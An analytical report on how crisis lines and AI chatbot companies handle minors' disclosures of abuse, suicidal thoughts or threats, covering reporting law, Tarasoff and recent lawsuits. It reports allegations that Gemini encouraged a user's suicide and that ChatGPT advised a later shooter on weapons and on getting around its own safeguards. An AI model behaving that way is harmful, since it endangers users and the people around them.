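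A child who texts a crisis line can choose whether to identify herself, whereas a teacher already knows her name. *Child Maltreatment Disclosure to a Text Messaging–Based Crisis Service* (Schwab-Reese, Kanuri and Cash, 2019) examined all 244 conversations that led to a mandatory report between October 2015 and July 2017. The texters were 14 years old on average, 44% disclosed abuse in their first message, and nearly a quarter said they wanted to die. The paper also examined a sample of 50 other conversations containing words such as "abuse." Some of those children had withheld their details because they feared that a parent would find out, or because a caseworker had not helped them before.

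*I'm here to listen and want you to know* (Cash, Murfree and Schwab-Reese, 2020) looks at how counselors handled the 244 conversations. Counselors usually offered sympathy first. When they discussed mandatory reporting, many encouraged the child to think about the consequences before sharing anything that would allow a report.

The 244 reports in 21 months are very few for a service that had by then heard from hundreds of thousands of people, so much of the abuse that children described probably went unreported. Some of those children might have told nobody if a report had been automatic. Crisis Text Line is less strict about anonymity when someone's life is at risk. It passes on a texter's phone number in a suicidal emergency, but in the period studied a report of abuse depended on what the child agreed to reveal.

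### Lines that will not send help without consent

Trans Lifeline, an American peer support line staffed by trans people, rejects active rescue. *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* lists three exceptions: the caller asks for help, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse law requires a report. Trans Lifeline argues that police can be dangerous to trans people in crisis, and that an unwanted hospital bill or psychiatric hold can make a suicidal person's situation worse. Young callers have also described rescues by other lines that outed them as trans to their families. Some then faced abuse or lost their homes.

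Samaritans, which serves the United Kingdom and Ireland, respects an adult caller's freedom to make their own decisions, including the decision to die, and its volunteers will stay on the line. It does not extend this freedom to children. Being under 18 is one of the circumstances in which Samaritans may call emergency services against a caller's wishes, but it needs to know who and where the caller is, and its volunteers cannot see phone numbers. Samaritans NYC, a separate organization, promises callers to its New York hotline "absolute anonymity" and takes no action without their consent (Samaritans NYC, 2024).

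Childline, a British service for children, breaks confidentiality over some kinds of danger but not others. Childline's *Our confidentiality promise* lists the exceptions, which include a threat to the child's life or someone else's, and abuse by a teacher, police officer or other person in a position of trust who could hurt more children. Childline may also break confidentiality if the caller is seriously hurting someone, or if another child is being hurt and is too young to tell anyone. The list doesn't include violence by the caller's own father unless it endangers the caller's life or another child. Childline tells children that it can keep private some things a teacher would have to pass on.

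Before Childline breaks confidentiality, it tries to discuss this with the child. Otherwise it sends the child a message afterwards, and it asks whoever it told what they have done. It says it might tell ambulance crews, police, social services and other professionals, but does not mention parents.

### Does fear of rescue keep children away?

In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults, which Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring law enforcement and 40% that they would be forced to go to a hospital. CBS News reported a much lower figure, about one in five, for what appears to be the same poll. Neither report's figures show whether these worries kept anyone from calling.

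Trans Lifeline surveyed about 800 trans people in 2015. About 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and over half of those said they would feel unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of all respondents reported contact with police or emergency personnel because of a crisis call. That is surprisingly high if only 30% had ever called a hotline, unless many of the calls were to 911 or were made by someone else. The survey is decent evidence that trans people distrust hotlines, but a poor guide to how often hotlines send emergency responders.

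There is less evidence about minors. Fear of parents limits what some children reveal after they contact a crisis line, as shown by the texters who hid their names from Crisis Text Line. These studies don't include a count of the children who never made contact.

### What happens after a rescue

Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) notes that centers lack meaningful data on what happens to people after they make contact. Results for 988 as a whole are encouraging. Between July 2022 and December 2024, suicide deaths among people aged 15 to 34 were 11% below the level that earlier trends predicted, and the drop was larger in the ten states where use of 988 calls was highest. In a survey of 437 adult users, 88% said the call had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts.

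Neither result isolates the effect of active rescue. Only about one call in fifty leads to an emergency dispatch, so any benefit of 988 could come almost entirely from the conversations. Rescue surely saves some people whose attempt is already under way. But for people in danger who have not yet acted, there is no good measure of whether unwanted police visits prevent more deaths than they cause by deterring people from seeking help again.

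### The 14-year-old texts a crisis line

If the girl texted Crisis Text Line, her suicidal thoughts alone would probably not lead it to call emergency services. The counselor would ask whether she had a plan, the means and a time, and would help her think of a safe adult, perhaps an aunt. A supervisor would call 911 only if she planned to act that night and would not agree to any way of staying safe. Officers might then arrive at her father's home, so it would matter a great deal whether the supervisor had told them about him.

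Her father's violence would lead to a report if she gave her name and address. Childline might keep it private unless her life was in danger or her father was also hurting a younger child. If she said she wanted to hurt the classmate, either service would ask more questions, and both could break confidentiality if she had a serious plan. Even Trans Lifeline would call the authorities over a credible threat to the classmate.

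A chatbot would at least answer her immediately. GAO found that people who texted 988 waited an average of 44 seconds to more than 12 minutes for a reply, depending on the month. A chatbot can also prompt her to say whether she has a plan. But it has no trained person to judge her answer, ask the next question and arrange help while she is still there. An employee who reads the transcript an hour later cannot ask her who else is at home.

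Dispatches were more likely to be involuntary when someone called 988 about another person. From April to September 2021, centers recorded 4,150 voluntary and 4,043 involuntary dispatches for callers who were themselves in danger, compared with 744 voluntary and 1,316 involuntary dispatches when a third party called. This is partly unavoidable, because a person who is not on the line has no chance to agree. A chatbot company that calls the police about a user is in much the same position as that third party, and it usually knows less about the user's home than a friend or relative would.

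## Does existing law already oblige a chatbot company to report?

Existing law probably doesn't oblige a chatbot company to report most of what children disclose. Federal law requires online providers to report apparent sexual exploitation of children, but not beatings, suicidal thoughts or threats to classmates. Any wider obligation would have to come from state reporting laws, which legislatures wrote with human professionals in mind, or from negligence lawsuits, which are mostly at an early stage.

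### State laws on reporting abuse

In most states, the duty to report suspected abuse falls on people in listed professions. A chatbot has no profession, even if it sounds like a counselor, and the company that runs it is not a teacher, doctor or therapist. The state lists that include computer technicians come closest to covering such a company, but they are aimed at images of abuse and would be hard to apply to a company that stores a child's written account of a beating.

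The people who review flagged conversations are a harder case. Most probably aren't in a listed profession. But suppose a company hires a licensed therapist in California to review flagged chats, and she reads one in which a girl says her father hits her. The therapist's profession is on California's list, she learned of the abuse at work, and the duty is personal, so passing the chat to her manager would not be enough. The company could argue that she was working as a content moderator and not as anyone's therapist, and it isn't obvious who would win.

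Laws that require anyone who suspects abuse to report it, as in Texas, are more likely to apply to the company. A reviewer is a person, and legal codes often define "person" to include corporations, so on a plain reading these laws could apply to both. The duty is more doubtful when no employee opens an automated flag, because nobody at the company may have suspected abuse. If the child lives in Texas but the reviewer works in California or abroad, Texas would also have to show that its criminal law applies there. The reviewer may also not know the child's name or address, without which an agency can do little.

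No court appears to have ruled on whether either kind of state law applies to a chatbot company or its staff, so a reviewer in Texas who reads about a beating there should not assume she is exempt.

The U.S. Code also makes failure to report child abuse a federal crime, punishable by up to one year in prison. The law applies to certain professionals on federal land or in federal facilities and, since 2018, to some adults who work with young athletes, but not to chatbot companies.

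### The federal duty to report sexual exploitation

The reporting duty that binds online providers is in section 2258A of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Reporting requirements of providers*. A provider that gains actual knowledge of an apparent offense listed in the section must report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit, runs the tip line, reviews the reports and makes them available to law enforcement. The provider decides how much identifying information to include.

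The list covers making, sharing or possessing child sexual abuse material, sex trafficking of a minor, and enticing a minor into illegal sexual activity. If the facts show only that someone may be planning an offense involving child sexual abuse material, the provider may report it but does not have to.

Congress added trafficking and enticement to the reporting duty in the REPORT Act of May 2024. The act also raised the maximum fines for a knowing and willful failure to report, which had been $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for a later one, according to the U.S. Code (2022). They are now $850,000 and $1 million for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and $600,000 and $850,000 for other providers. The higher fines apply to OpenAI, which reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

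Providers do not have to monitor their users or search for offenses, and a legal duty to search would raise a Fourth Amendment problem. A company that never looks at its users' chats will therefore have little to report. The section leaves open whether an automated flag gives a company actual knowledge or an employee has to read the conversation first.

These reporting requirements normally don't cover a 14-year-old's message that her father hits her. Beating a child is a crime under state law, but it is not on the federal list, and her message contains no sexual image and describes no trafficking or enticement. Suicidal thoughts and a wish to hurt a classmate are not on the list either.

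Even sexual abuse can fall outside the federal reporting duty. If a girl writes that her uncle molests her, the company may have no federal duty to report it unless he also filmed her, sold her or used something like a phone or the internet to entice her. The girl in Cha and colleagues' test message, who wanted gift ideas for her 33-year-old partner, might be a victim of enticement if he had courted her online, but her question about gifts would hardly show that.

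### Permission to disclose in an emergency

The Stored Communications Act, a federal privacy law from 1986, generally forbids the services it covers from disclosing what their users write. An exception lets a provider disclose a user's messages to a government agency if it believes in good faith that someone could die or be seriously hurt and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. The danger can be to "any person," including the user, so the exception applies to a child about to attempt suicide as well as to one about to attack somebody.

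The exception allows but does not require a company to call the police, so a company that reads a credible threat and does nothing has not broken this law.

The exception also covers only disclosure to government agencies, so a company that wants to message a parent, or the parents of a threatened classmate, needs another basis, such as the user's consent. Even a report to an agency about a father's violence might not qualify unless the violence threatens death or serious injury and the danger is urgent. If the act covers a chatbot company, the company might therefore need another legal justification to report a father who slaps his daughter, although a teacher would be required to report him.

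It is unclear whether the act covers chatbots. It applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process data for the public. Email clearly belongs to the first group, but ChatGPT fits it badly because users are writing only to the company's own software. The argument for coverage is stronger under the second group, since a chatbot stores and processes what people type.

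OpenAI relied on the act when it tried to keep chat logs sealed in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court in San Francisco, found that OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She was deciding whether documents should stay sealed, and she did not rule that the act never covers chatbots.

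If chatbots fall outside the act, companies have more freedom to disclose, but still no duty to do so. A clear ruling that chatbots belong to neither of the two groups of services the act covers would also cast doubt on the one reporting duty that companies now have, because federal law uses the same two groups to define the providers that must report to NCMEC.

### Could a company have a therapist's duty?

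A court could find a duty even without a statute. California had no statute on the point when its Supreme Court decided *Tarasoff*. The court applied the law of negligence, under which a bystander normally has no duty to rescue a stranger.

In *Tarasoff* the exception was the therapist's special relationship with the patient. A person can also be liable without such a relationship. Someone who helped create the danger generally owes reasonable care, and someone who takes on the job of protecting others can be liable for doing it carelessly, particularly if people relied on it.

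A chatbot company's relationship with a user resembles therapy in some ways. The user may confide in the chatbot for months, and the company can scan what she writes for signs of danger. But nobody at the company has agreed to treat her, and most people use chatbots for more ordinary things. California's Supreme Court declined to impose a duty on pastors to prevent a parishioner's suicide, and it may hesitate to impose a similar duty on a software company.

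Lior argues that courts should extend *Tarasoff* to AI companies anyway. A therapist who warns a victim has to break a promise of secrecy, but confidentiality norms for chatbot companies are much weaker, and Lior concludes that this makes a duty to protect easier to justify. Courts also would not have to decide whether a chatbot is a defective product, because they could ask whether the company responded reasonably to what it knew.

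The argument from weak privacy is less persuasive for children. A child may expect her chats to stay private even if the law gives her little protection, and chatbots attract young people partly because they feel private. If she learned that the company might call the police, she could stop confiding in the chatbot, as the therapists in *Tarasoff* feared their patients would.

Lior acknowledges that predicting violence is very difficult. Even trained therapists struggle with it, and content moderators may have no such training. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Al Jazeera that current models cannot reliably distinguish a hypothetical conversation from one likely to lead to harm. The article, republished by the Dominican Republic Post as *The chatbot murder guide* (2026), describes a case from August 2026 in which Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, reported a user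 to San Francisco police over conversations that allegedly threatened its chief executive. The man told a newspaper that he had been joking, and police neither charged nor detained him. The *Tarasoff* majority accepted some unnecessary warnings to save lives, but it was thinking of therapists, who see a limited number of patients. A company with hundreds of millions of users could produce far more such warnings.

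It may also be unclear whom to warn. Poddar's therapist could easily have worked out whom he meant, but many people who write about violence to a chatbot name no target. Lior notes that courts have disagreed about such cases since *Tarasoff*. Some require only that the harm was foreseeable, while others require a closer link between the danger and a particular victim. If a 14-year-old says she wants to hurt a classmate, the company can narrow the possible victims to one school, but only if it can find out which school she attends.

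To address these problems, Lior proposes starting with a duty limited to conversations that a company's automated systems already flag as potentially dangerous. A broader duty might give companies a reason not to monitor at all, since they could then plead ignorance, although Lior expects courts to reject willful blindness. The narrow duty has a milder version of the same weakness, because the company chooses what its software flags and could reduce its legal exposure by flagging less.

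A California court would also have to decide which version of *Tarasoff* to extend. The 1976 duty included dangers that a therapist should have recognized but did not. The legislature has since narrowed therapists' liability through section 43.92 of the Civil Code, but a chatbot company is not a psychotherapist and could not automatically claim that protection, so it might owe the wider duty. It would be strange to hold a software company to a stricter rule than a psychiatrist, and a court could avoid this by applying the statute's limits to the company too.

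Lior would consider extending the duty to self-harm, with a warning to the authorities or a designated relative, depending on the user's age and circumstances. In California, *Bellah v. Greenson* is an obstacle. The court held that a psychiatrist did not have to tell parents that their daughter was suicidal, so it is hard to see why a chatbot company would have to, unless a court gave more weight to the user's age. The daughter, Tammy Bellah, was not living with her parents, and the case did not concern a 14-year-old at home.

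### The lawsuits over suicides

Families who sue chatbot companies rarely rely on a duty to report alone. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, they usually combine product liability claims with a negligence claim that the company should have had reasonable safeguards. The product claims often include "failure to warn," which normally refers to warning customers that a product is dangerous rather than telling the police about a dangerous customer. This approach avoids the rule that bystanders have no duty to rescue, because a company whose product caused the harm is not a bystander.

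In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an early test, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, a service that offers conversations with fictional characters, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed claims against the company to proceed. CHILD USA, a child protection think tank, notes that the judge rejected the argument that the First Amendment categorically protects what a chatbot writes. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the judge made no findings about what the company knew or did. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed in principle to settle, which makes a final ruling on the company's duties unlikely.

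*Raine v. OpenAI* deals more directly with what a company does after it detects danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his family sued in August 2025. The family's law firm, Edelson, describes the case in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own monitoring system repeatedly flagged Adam's messages, and the firm says no meaningful intervention followed.

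If the family proves this, it will have shown that OpenAI's systems detected signs of danger, but it will still have to persuade the court that the company had a duty to act on them. In *Eisel*, school counselors had a duty to act once they knew of a girl's suicidal intent, but a school already has a special relationship with its pupils. OpenAI had no parental alerts at the time and introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the family sued.

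By February 2026, a court had coordinated several mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California. OpenAI reported on February 27 that the court had not yet assigned a judge and that the plaintiffs' lawyers intended to file more cases. The company asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out relevant facts. That request is reasonable, but most of the relevant facts are in OpenAI's own records, which the families cannot see until the case is further along.

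*Gavalas v. Google* raises the same question about flags, though it concerns an adult. On March 4, 2026, Jonathan Gavalas's father sued Google over his son's suicide. He alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had what amounted to a romantic relationship with Jonathan and encouraged him to die so that the two could be together. According to the complaint, as Lior recounts it, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content, but the company never restricted or suspended it.

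Lior sees ample warning signs in this, comparable to those in *Tarasoff*. But a system set to catch "sensitive content" may flag a lot of harmless material, and 38 flags do not show that any employee read the conversations. A court would need to know what triggered each flag and what Google's rules required staff to do next.

### Tumbler Ridge

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge come closest to the facts of *Tarasoff*, because people at the company discussed whether to call the police and decided against it.

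OpenAI has acknowledged the main events. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in the town of Tumbler Ridge, because of what she had written. It considered alerting the police but decided the conversations did not meet its threshold, which required evidence of an immediate risk of severe physical harm to others. Van Rootselaar then opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. On February 10, 2026, she killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself.

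She was 18 at the time of the attack, so in June 2025 she was 17 or had recently turned 18. Judge Corley's ruling describes her as having "identified herself as a minor" to ChatGPT. If she was still 17 when OpenAI reviewed her account, the company had a child's disclosure that she might hurt other people. A different response might have protected her as well as other people.

The public does not yet know exactly what OpenAI's staff read in June 2025. In the fall of 2026, the magazine Mother Jones published some of her reported conversations, quoting unnamed sources. ChatGPT reportedly gave her advice about weapons and about getting around its own safeguards. Such conversations could support a claim that the product contributed to the attack, but they do not show what the reviewers knew when they decided not to call.

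OpenAI's threshold was stricter than the rule for therapists in requiring immediate danger. Under *Tarasoff*, the danger must be serious but need not be immediate. Poddar carried out his threat about two months after his psychologist heard it. A therapist who heard a serious threat against an identifiable victim in June could not have ignored it just because the attack seemed months away.

In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted law enforcement (Michigan Public, 2026). Such an apology is not an admission that the company had a legal duty to do so.

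The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who survived being shot in the head, sued in British Columbia in March. In April, lawyers for seven people affected by the shooting sued in California. Their claims include failing to warn the authorities and aiding and abetting the shooting, according to Narcity's *Tumbler Ridge families sue Altman and OpenAI*. Gebala's complaint also alleges that OpenAI designed the model behind ChatGPT to accept and elaborate on violent thoughts instead of challenging them. Thirty more plaintiffs joined in September, bringing the total to 37 claims, according to Global News's *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. They include students, teachers and a principal who were at the school.

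The province of British Columbia filed its own lawsuit in San Francisco on September 21, 2026. According to Weichel (2026), in the CTV News article *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, the province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," according to the filing. The province also alleges that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe and claimed to protect minors and the public from its dangers. If the province can prove that, it could argue that OpenAI had taken on the job of protecting people and did it carelessly. No court has yet decided whether any of these allegations are true.

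The telephone call recalls *Eisel*, where the Maryland judges also stressed how little effort a call would have taken. But the province has to show that a call would have made a difference. In *Tarasoff*, Moore did alert the campus police about Poddar, and they detained him and let him go. A court would have to work out what Canadian police would have done in June 2025 with a report about violent conversations, and whether that would have prevented a shooting eight months later. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee considers the province's legal theory new and the obstacles real.

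OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in Canada. It says, among other things, that the police officers, mental health providers and school officials who could explain what happened are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to testify (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026). The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that it was in the United States that OpenAI decided not to report. If OpenAI wins this argument, a Canadian court may decide whether the company had a duty to report, and its ruling would not bind any American court.

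OpenAI has addressed the question of duty more directly in Florida, where a woman is suing it over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI answers that it had no way of knowing about the attack in advance and no obligation to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The first defense is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI staff had reviewed the account.

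Judge Corley has ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's chat logs on December 8, 2026, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. The logs may show whether she named a person or a school before OpenAI banned her first account. If she didn't, the plaintiffs will have a harder time relying on *Tarasoff*.

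## What do chatbot companies do when a minor discloses?

With so few legal duties, chatbot companies decide for themselves how to handle most disclosures. OpenAI has published a good deal about its process, which it built over about a year. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, including alerts about a linked teen's distress. In January 2026 it added age prediction, software that estimates from behavior whether an account belongs to a minor. In July it began alerting parents when it closes a linked teen's account over violence. In August it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a version for under-18s, and added alerts about eating disorders. On October 30 it reported making more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter.

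### Working out who is a minor

OpenAI can treat a disclosure as a child's only if it knows or guesses that the user is a child. According to *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places users in the teen version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. When the company rolled out age prediction, it said that the software considers how long an account has existed, what times of day it is active, how its use changes over time and what age the user gave. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI gives the user the teen version.

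OpenAI has since strengthened the system so that it keeps checking for new signals and can move someone into the teen version later (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). An adult the software mistakes for a minor can prove their age through Persona, an identity verification company.

The software can mistake an adult for a minor or a minor for an adult, and only the first mistake is likely to come to light. An adult placed in the teen version will notice the restrictions and can appeal, but a 14-year-old placed in the adult version has no reason to complain and may not know that anything is missing. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), a blog post analyzing the October announcement, points out that OpenAI gave no figures on how many users it wrongly places in the teen version. For disclosures,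 the share of children it wrongly treats as adults would matter more.

Children under 13 are not supposed to use ChatGPT. Many 9- to 12-year-olds use chatbots anyway, and those who use ChatGPT have presumably given a false age or borrowed someone's account. If a child shares an account with her mother, the mother's habits may well keep the software from detecting the child.

Knowing a user's age also does not tell OpenAI who her parents are. Even if the software correctly concludes that a girl is 14, OpenAI can alert a parent only if she and the parent have both chosen to link their accounts.

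### The chatbot's reply

The chatbot's reply is the only part of the process that every child gets, and it arrives within seconds. The replies described in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) are all crisis referrals. OpenAI says ChatGPT shows local crisis resources to users in distress and encourages them to contact a mental health professional or someone they trust. In the most serious cases, it directs them to emergency help.

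Advising an abused child to talk to "someone they trust" is better than advising them to talk to "your parents," because the child can then avoid an abusive parent. It still assumes that the child can think of someone they trust.

Under OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT for Teens should also not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. OpenAI wants it to support a teenager's relationships with people rather than replace them. This aim is sensible but hard to carry out during a disclosure, when a child who has finally told someone may take "talk to an adult" as a polite way of ending the conversation.

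OpenAI also says it has improved ChatGPT's ability to notice warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several. This matters for children, who often disclose a little at a time.

### Flags and human review

While the chatbot replies, other software scans what users write and upload. In April, OpenAI listed several such tools, including classifiers, which sort text into categories, and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. When a tool flags a conversation or an account, a trained employee or contractor reviews it along with the surrounding messages and any pattern over time.

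The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a breach of OpenAI's rules, or pass the case on because the user may commit violence. OpenAI bans users for serious breaches, tries to close their other accounts, and tries to stop them from opening new ones, though they can appeal. A smaller group investigates cases that suggest serious real-world harm in more depth and rates the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

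Most of these systems look for users who break the rules. A girl who writes that her father hits her has not broken any, so it is unclear what would bring her message to a reviewer. Suicidal minors have not broken any rules either, but OpenAI has a separate process for alerting their parents, and it has not described a separate process for minors who are being beaten.

The April account also gives no deadline for the review. A California teacher must report abuse by phone immediately, and a 988 counselor decides about an emergency during the call. Human review should prevent some mistaken alerts, but it delays help for a child in immediate danger.

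### When the danger is suicide

If the software and the reviewers find possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the linked parent. It calls these cases rare. The parent gets only the information needed to support the teen's safety and cannot read the chats. Unlike a parent called by a school counselor, the parent cannot ask the reviewer questions.

The alerts may not work on the first day, so a parent who links an account after a frightening evening could get none that night. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at Common Sense Media's research arm received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. OpenAI responded by telling Reuters that linking two accounts and activating the alerts can take several hours, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report.

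It is less clear what happens if no parent responds. In 2025 OpenAI generally did not refer self-harm cases to the police. But that September Sam Altman announced that if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. When OpenAI launched parental controls later that month, it said it was still working out when and how it would contact the authorities.

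In its April 2026 account, OpenAI mentions police only in connection with harm to others, and parents in connection with a teen's distress. It does not mention the rule that Altman announced. OpenAI may have put the rule into practice, but a parent cannot tell from that account.

The rule would also be difficult to apply. A parent may not read an alert that arrives, so OpenAI would need some check, such as asking the parent to acknowledge it, before it could say that it had failed to reach anyone. For a teen with no linked parent, OpenAI would have to decide whether to go straight to the authorities. Even if it did, it might not know where the teen was.

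In April OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact to be notified if the user might need support. A woman with a violent husband could name her sister, for example. A 14-year-old with a violent father has more need of that choice but doesn't get it, because notifications go to whichever parent linked the account.

### When the danger is to someone else

OpenAI said in April that it notifies police when a conversation indicates an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others. In 2025 it had said only that it might. It also said in April that the criteria are flexible, because a user planning violence may never mention a target, method or time to ChatGPT.

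The criterion does not require an identifiable victim, unlike the therapist's duty in California, but the risk must still be imminent. The flexible wording would probably have made it easier to report the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, but it would not have guaranteed a report, because the attack was eight months away.

The April account gives no separate criterion for minors. A 14-year-old and a 40-year-old who write the same threat apparently face the same test, although their threats call for different inquiries. A school threat assessment team would talk to the 14-year-old to find out whether the threat was still serious. OpenAI's reviewers have a transcript, which may not be enough to tell an angry teenager from a dangerous one.

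OpenAI alerts a linked parent if it deactivates a teen's account over violent threats or acts of violence, according to its *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The company consulted Moonshot, an organization that works to prevent online violence. Moonshot's founder, Vidhya Ramalingam, called such notices "a critical first step" that lets families seek help early.

How early the alert comes is debatable, because OpenAI sends it after banning a teen's account. A parent may hear nothing about worrying messages that did not lead to a ban. In October, OpenAI said it was working on an earlier alert, for when it pauses a teen's account because the teen has repeatedly discussed violence. Neither alert goes to the school or to the family of a threatened classmate.

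OpenAI announced in the same post that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically if someone seemed fixated on violence or on seriously hurting another person. Several such endings could lead to a temporary pause of the account. Teens will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Withholding that information does a child very little harm, but ending the chat does more, because a teenager who is frightened by her own violent thoughts can seem fixated too, and she loses the only place where she has talked about them. OpenAI says teens will still be able to use ChatGPT to de-escalate violence, seek support and connect with a trusted adult, but whether they can depends on how soon the software ends the chat.

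### What 200 police referrals amount to

The October announcement gave the number of OpenAI's police referrals but hardly any detail. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not name the countries or agencies involved, report how many referrals led to arrests, or compare the total with an earlier quarter. It also gave no breakdown by age, so the referrals could have involved no minors or mostly minors.

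OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, published earlier that October, puts ChatGPT's users at 1.2 billion, so the total works out at about one referral for every six million users in three months. OpenAI may call the police only in extreme cases, or it may miss many serious ones. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how many cases reviewers considered and rejected.

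OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as evidence. One concerns a Brazilian farmer, aged 36, whose conversations with ChatGPT over two months allegedly included plans to kill his son, aged eight, and to attack the police. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody, with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty and objects that OpenAI handed over his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

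If the farmer was planning what he is accused of, the referral may have saved a child's life. But his arrest must have been in June, so the referral was not one of the 200 OpenAI made between July and September. The lawyer's objection also matters for minors, because a teenager's violent message may read very differently if the chatbot had suggested the subject or was playing a character at the time. Police would need both sides of the conversation to see that.

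OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the error rate of its age prediction.

The October 7 figures on teen use do not fill the gap. Teens spent an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Nearly half of those who saw a break reminder stopped within five minutes. Average use is a poor guide to disclosures, which take one message and probably come disproportionately from the heaviest users.

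### Reports about abuse images, but no route for abuse

OpenAI reports far more often to NCMEC than to the police. It made 126,597 CyberTipline reports between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is roughly 300 reports to NCMEC for every police referral, although the two figures cover different periods.

The federal reporting duty explains part of the gap, since it covers abuse material but not threats. Technology explains some of the rest, because software can match a known image against a database with little doubt about what it shows, while someone has to judge whether a threat is real.

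These reports mostly concern people who exploit children, not children asking for help. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says the company reports anyone who uploads or tries to generate abuse material and immediately bans the account. If its staff see evidence that abuse is continuing, they investigate further and send NCMEC a supplementary report for priority handling, which could rescue a child whose abuser uses ChatGPT.

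Read literally, OpenAI's policy also applies to children who upload images of their own abuse. If a boy being blackmailed with a nude picture of himself showed it to ChatGPT and asked what to do, the policy would require OpenAI to report him and close his account. The report might well bring help, since NCMEC deals with victims of such blackmail, but losing his account while asking for advice would look to him like punishment. ChatGPT for Teens now reminds users not to upload sensitive images, which should prevent some of these cases.

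In November 2026 OpenAI announced further measures in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, including a new tool for detecting abuse material and messages that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help." The wording suggests that the messages are meant more for people at risk of offending than for children who have been abused.

OpenAI appears to have published no process for referring a case to child protection services when a child writes that a parent beats or molests her. The company lists parents, police and NCMEC as recipients of its alerts and reports, but no state or county agency. It might refer some of these cases to police, because "harm to others" could include harm that a father is about to do to his daughter. But that criterion is written for users who threaten violence, and here the user is the victim.

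Child protection in the United States is local, so to make a report, OpenAI would need to know who a child is and which county they live in. Crisis Text Line handles the same problem by letting children decide whether to identify themselves. A chatbot could offer the same choice, but the company would then need people to make the reports.

### How other companies compare

Among the other large chatbot companies, Character.AI and Anthropic try to keep minors from having open-ended conversations with their chatbots, while Google, Meta and Snap allow them with restrictions. The companies revise these rules every few months, so the dates in the table matter.

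| Company | Minors' access | What parents learn | Human review | Police referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Ages 13 to 17, in a teen version since August 2026 | Alerts on self-harm, eating disorders and accounts closed for violence, if linked | Trained staff read flagged chats | For imminent and credible risk to others |
| Character.AI | No open-ended chat for under-18s since November 2025 | Weekly summary of time spent and characters used, introduced in March 2025 | Little public detail | No known public criterion |
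| Google (Gemini) | Teens, and since 2025 under-13s whose parents allow it | A notice when a child under 13 first uses it | Reviewers read a sample of chats, largely to improve the product | May inform a government agency to prevent death or serious injury |
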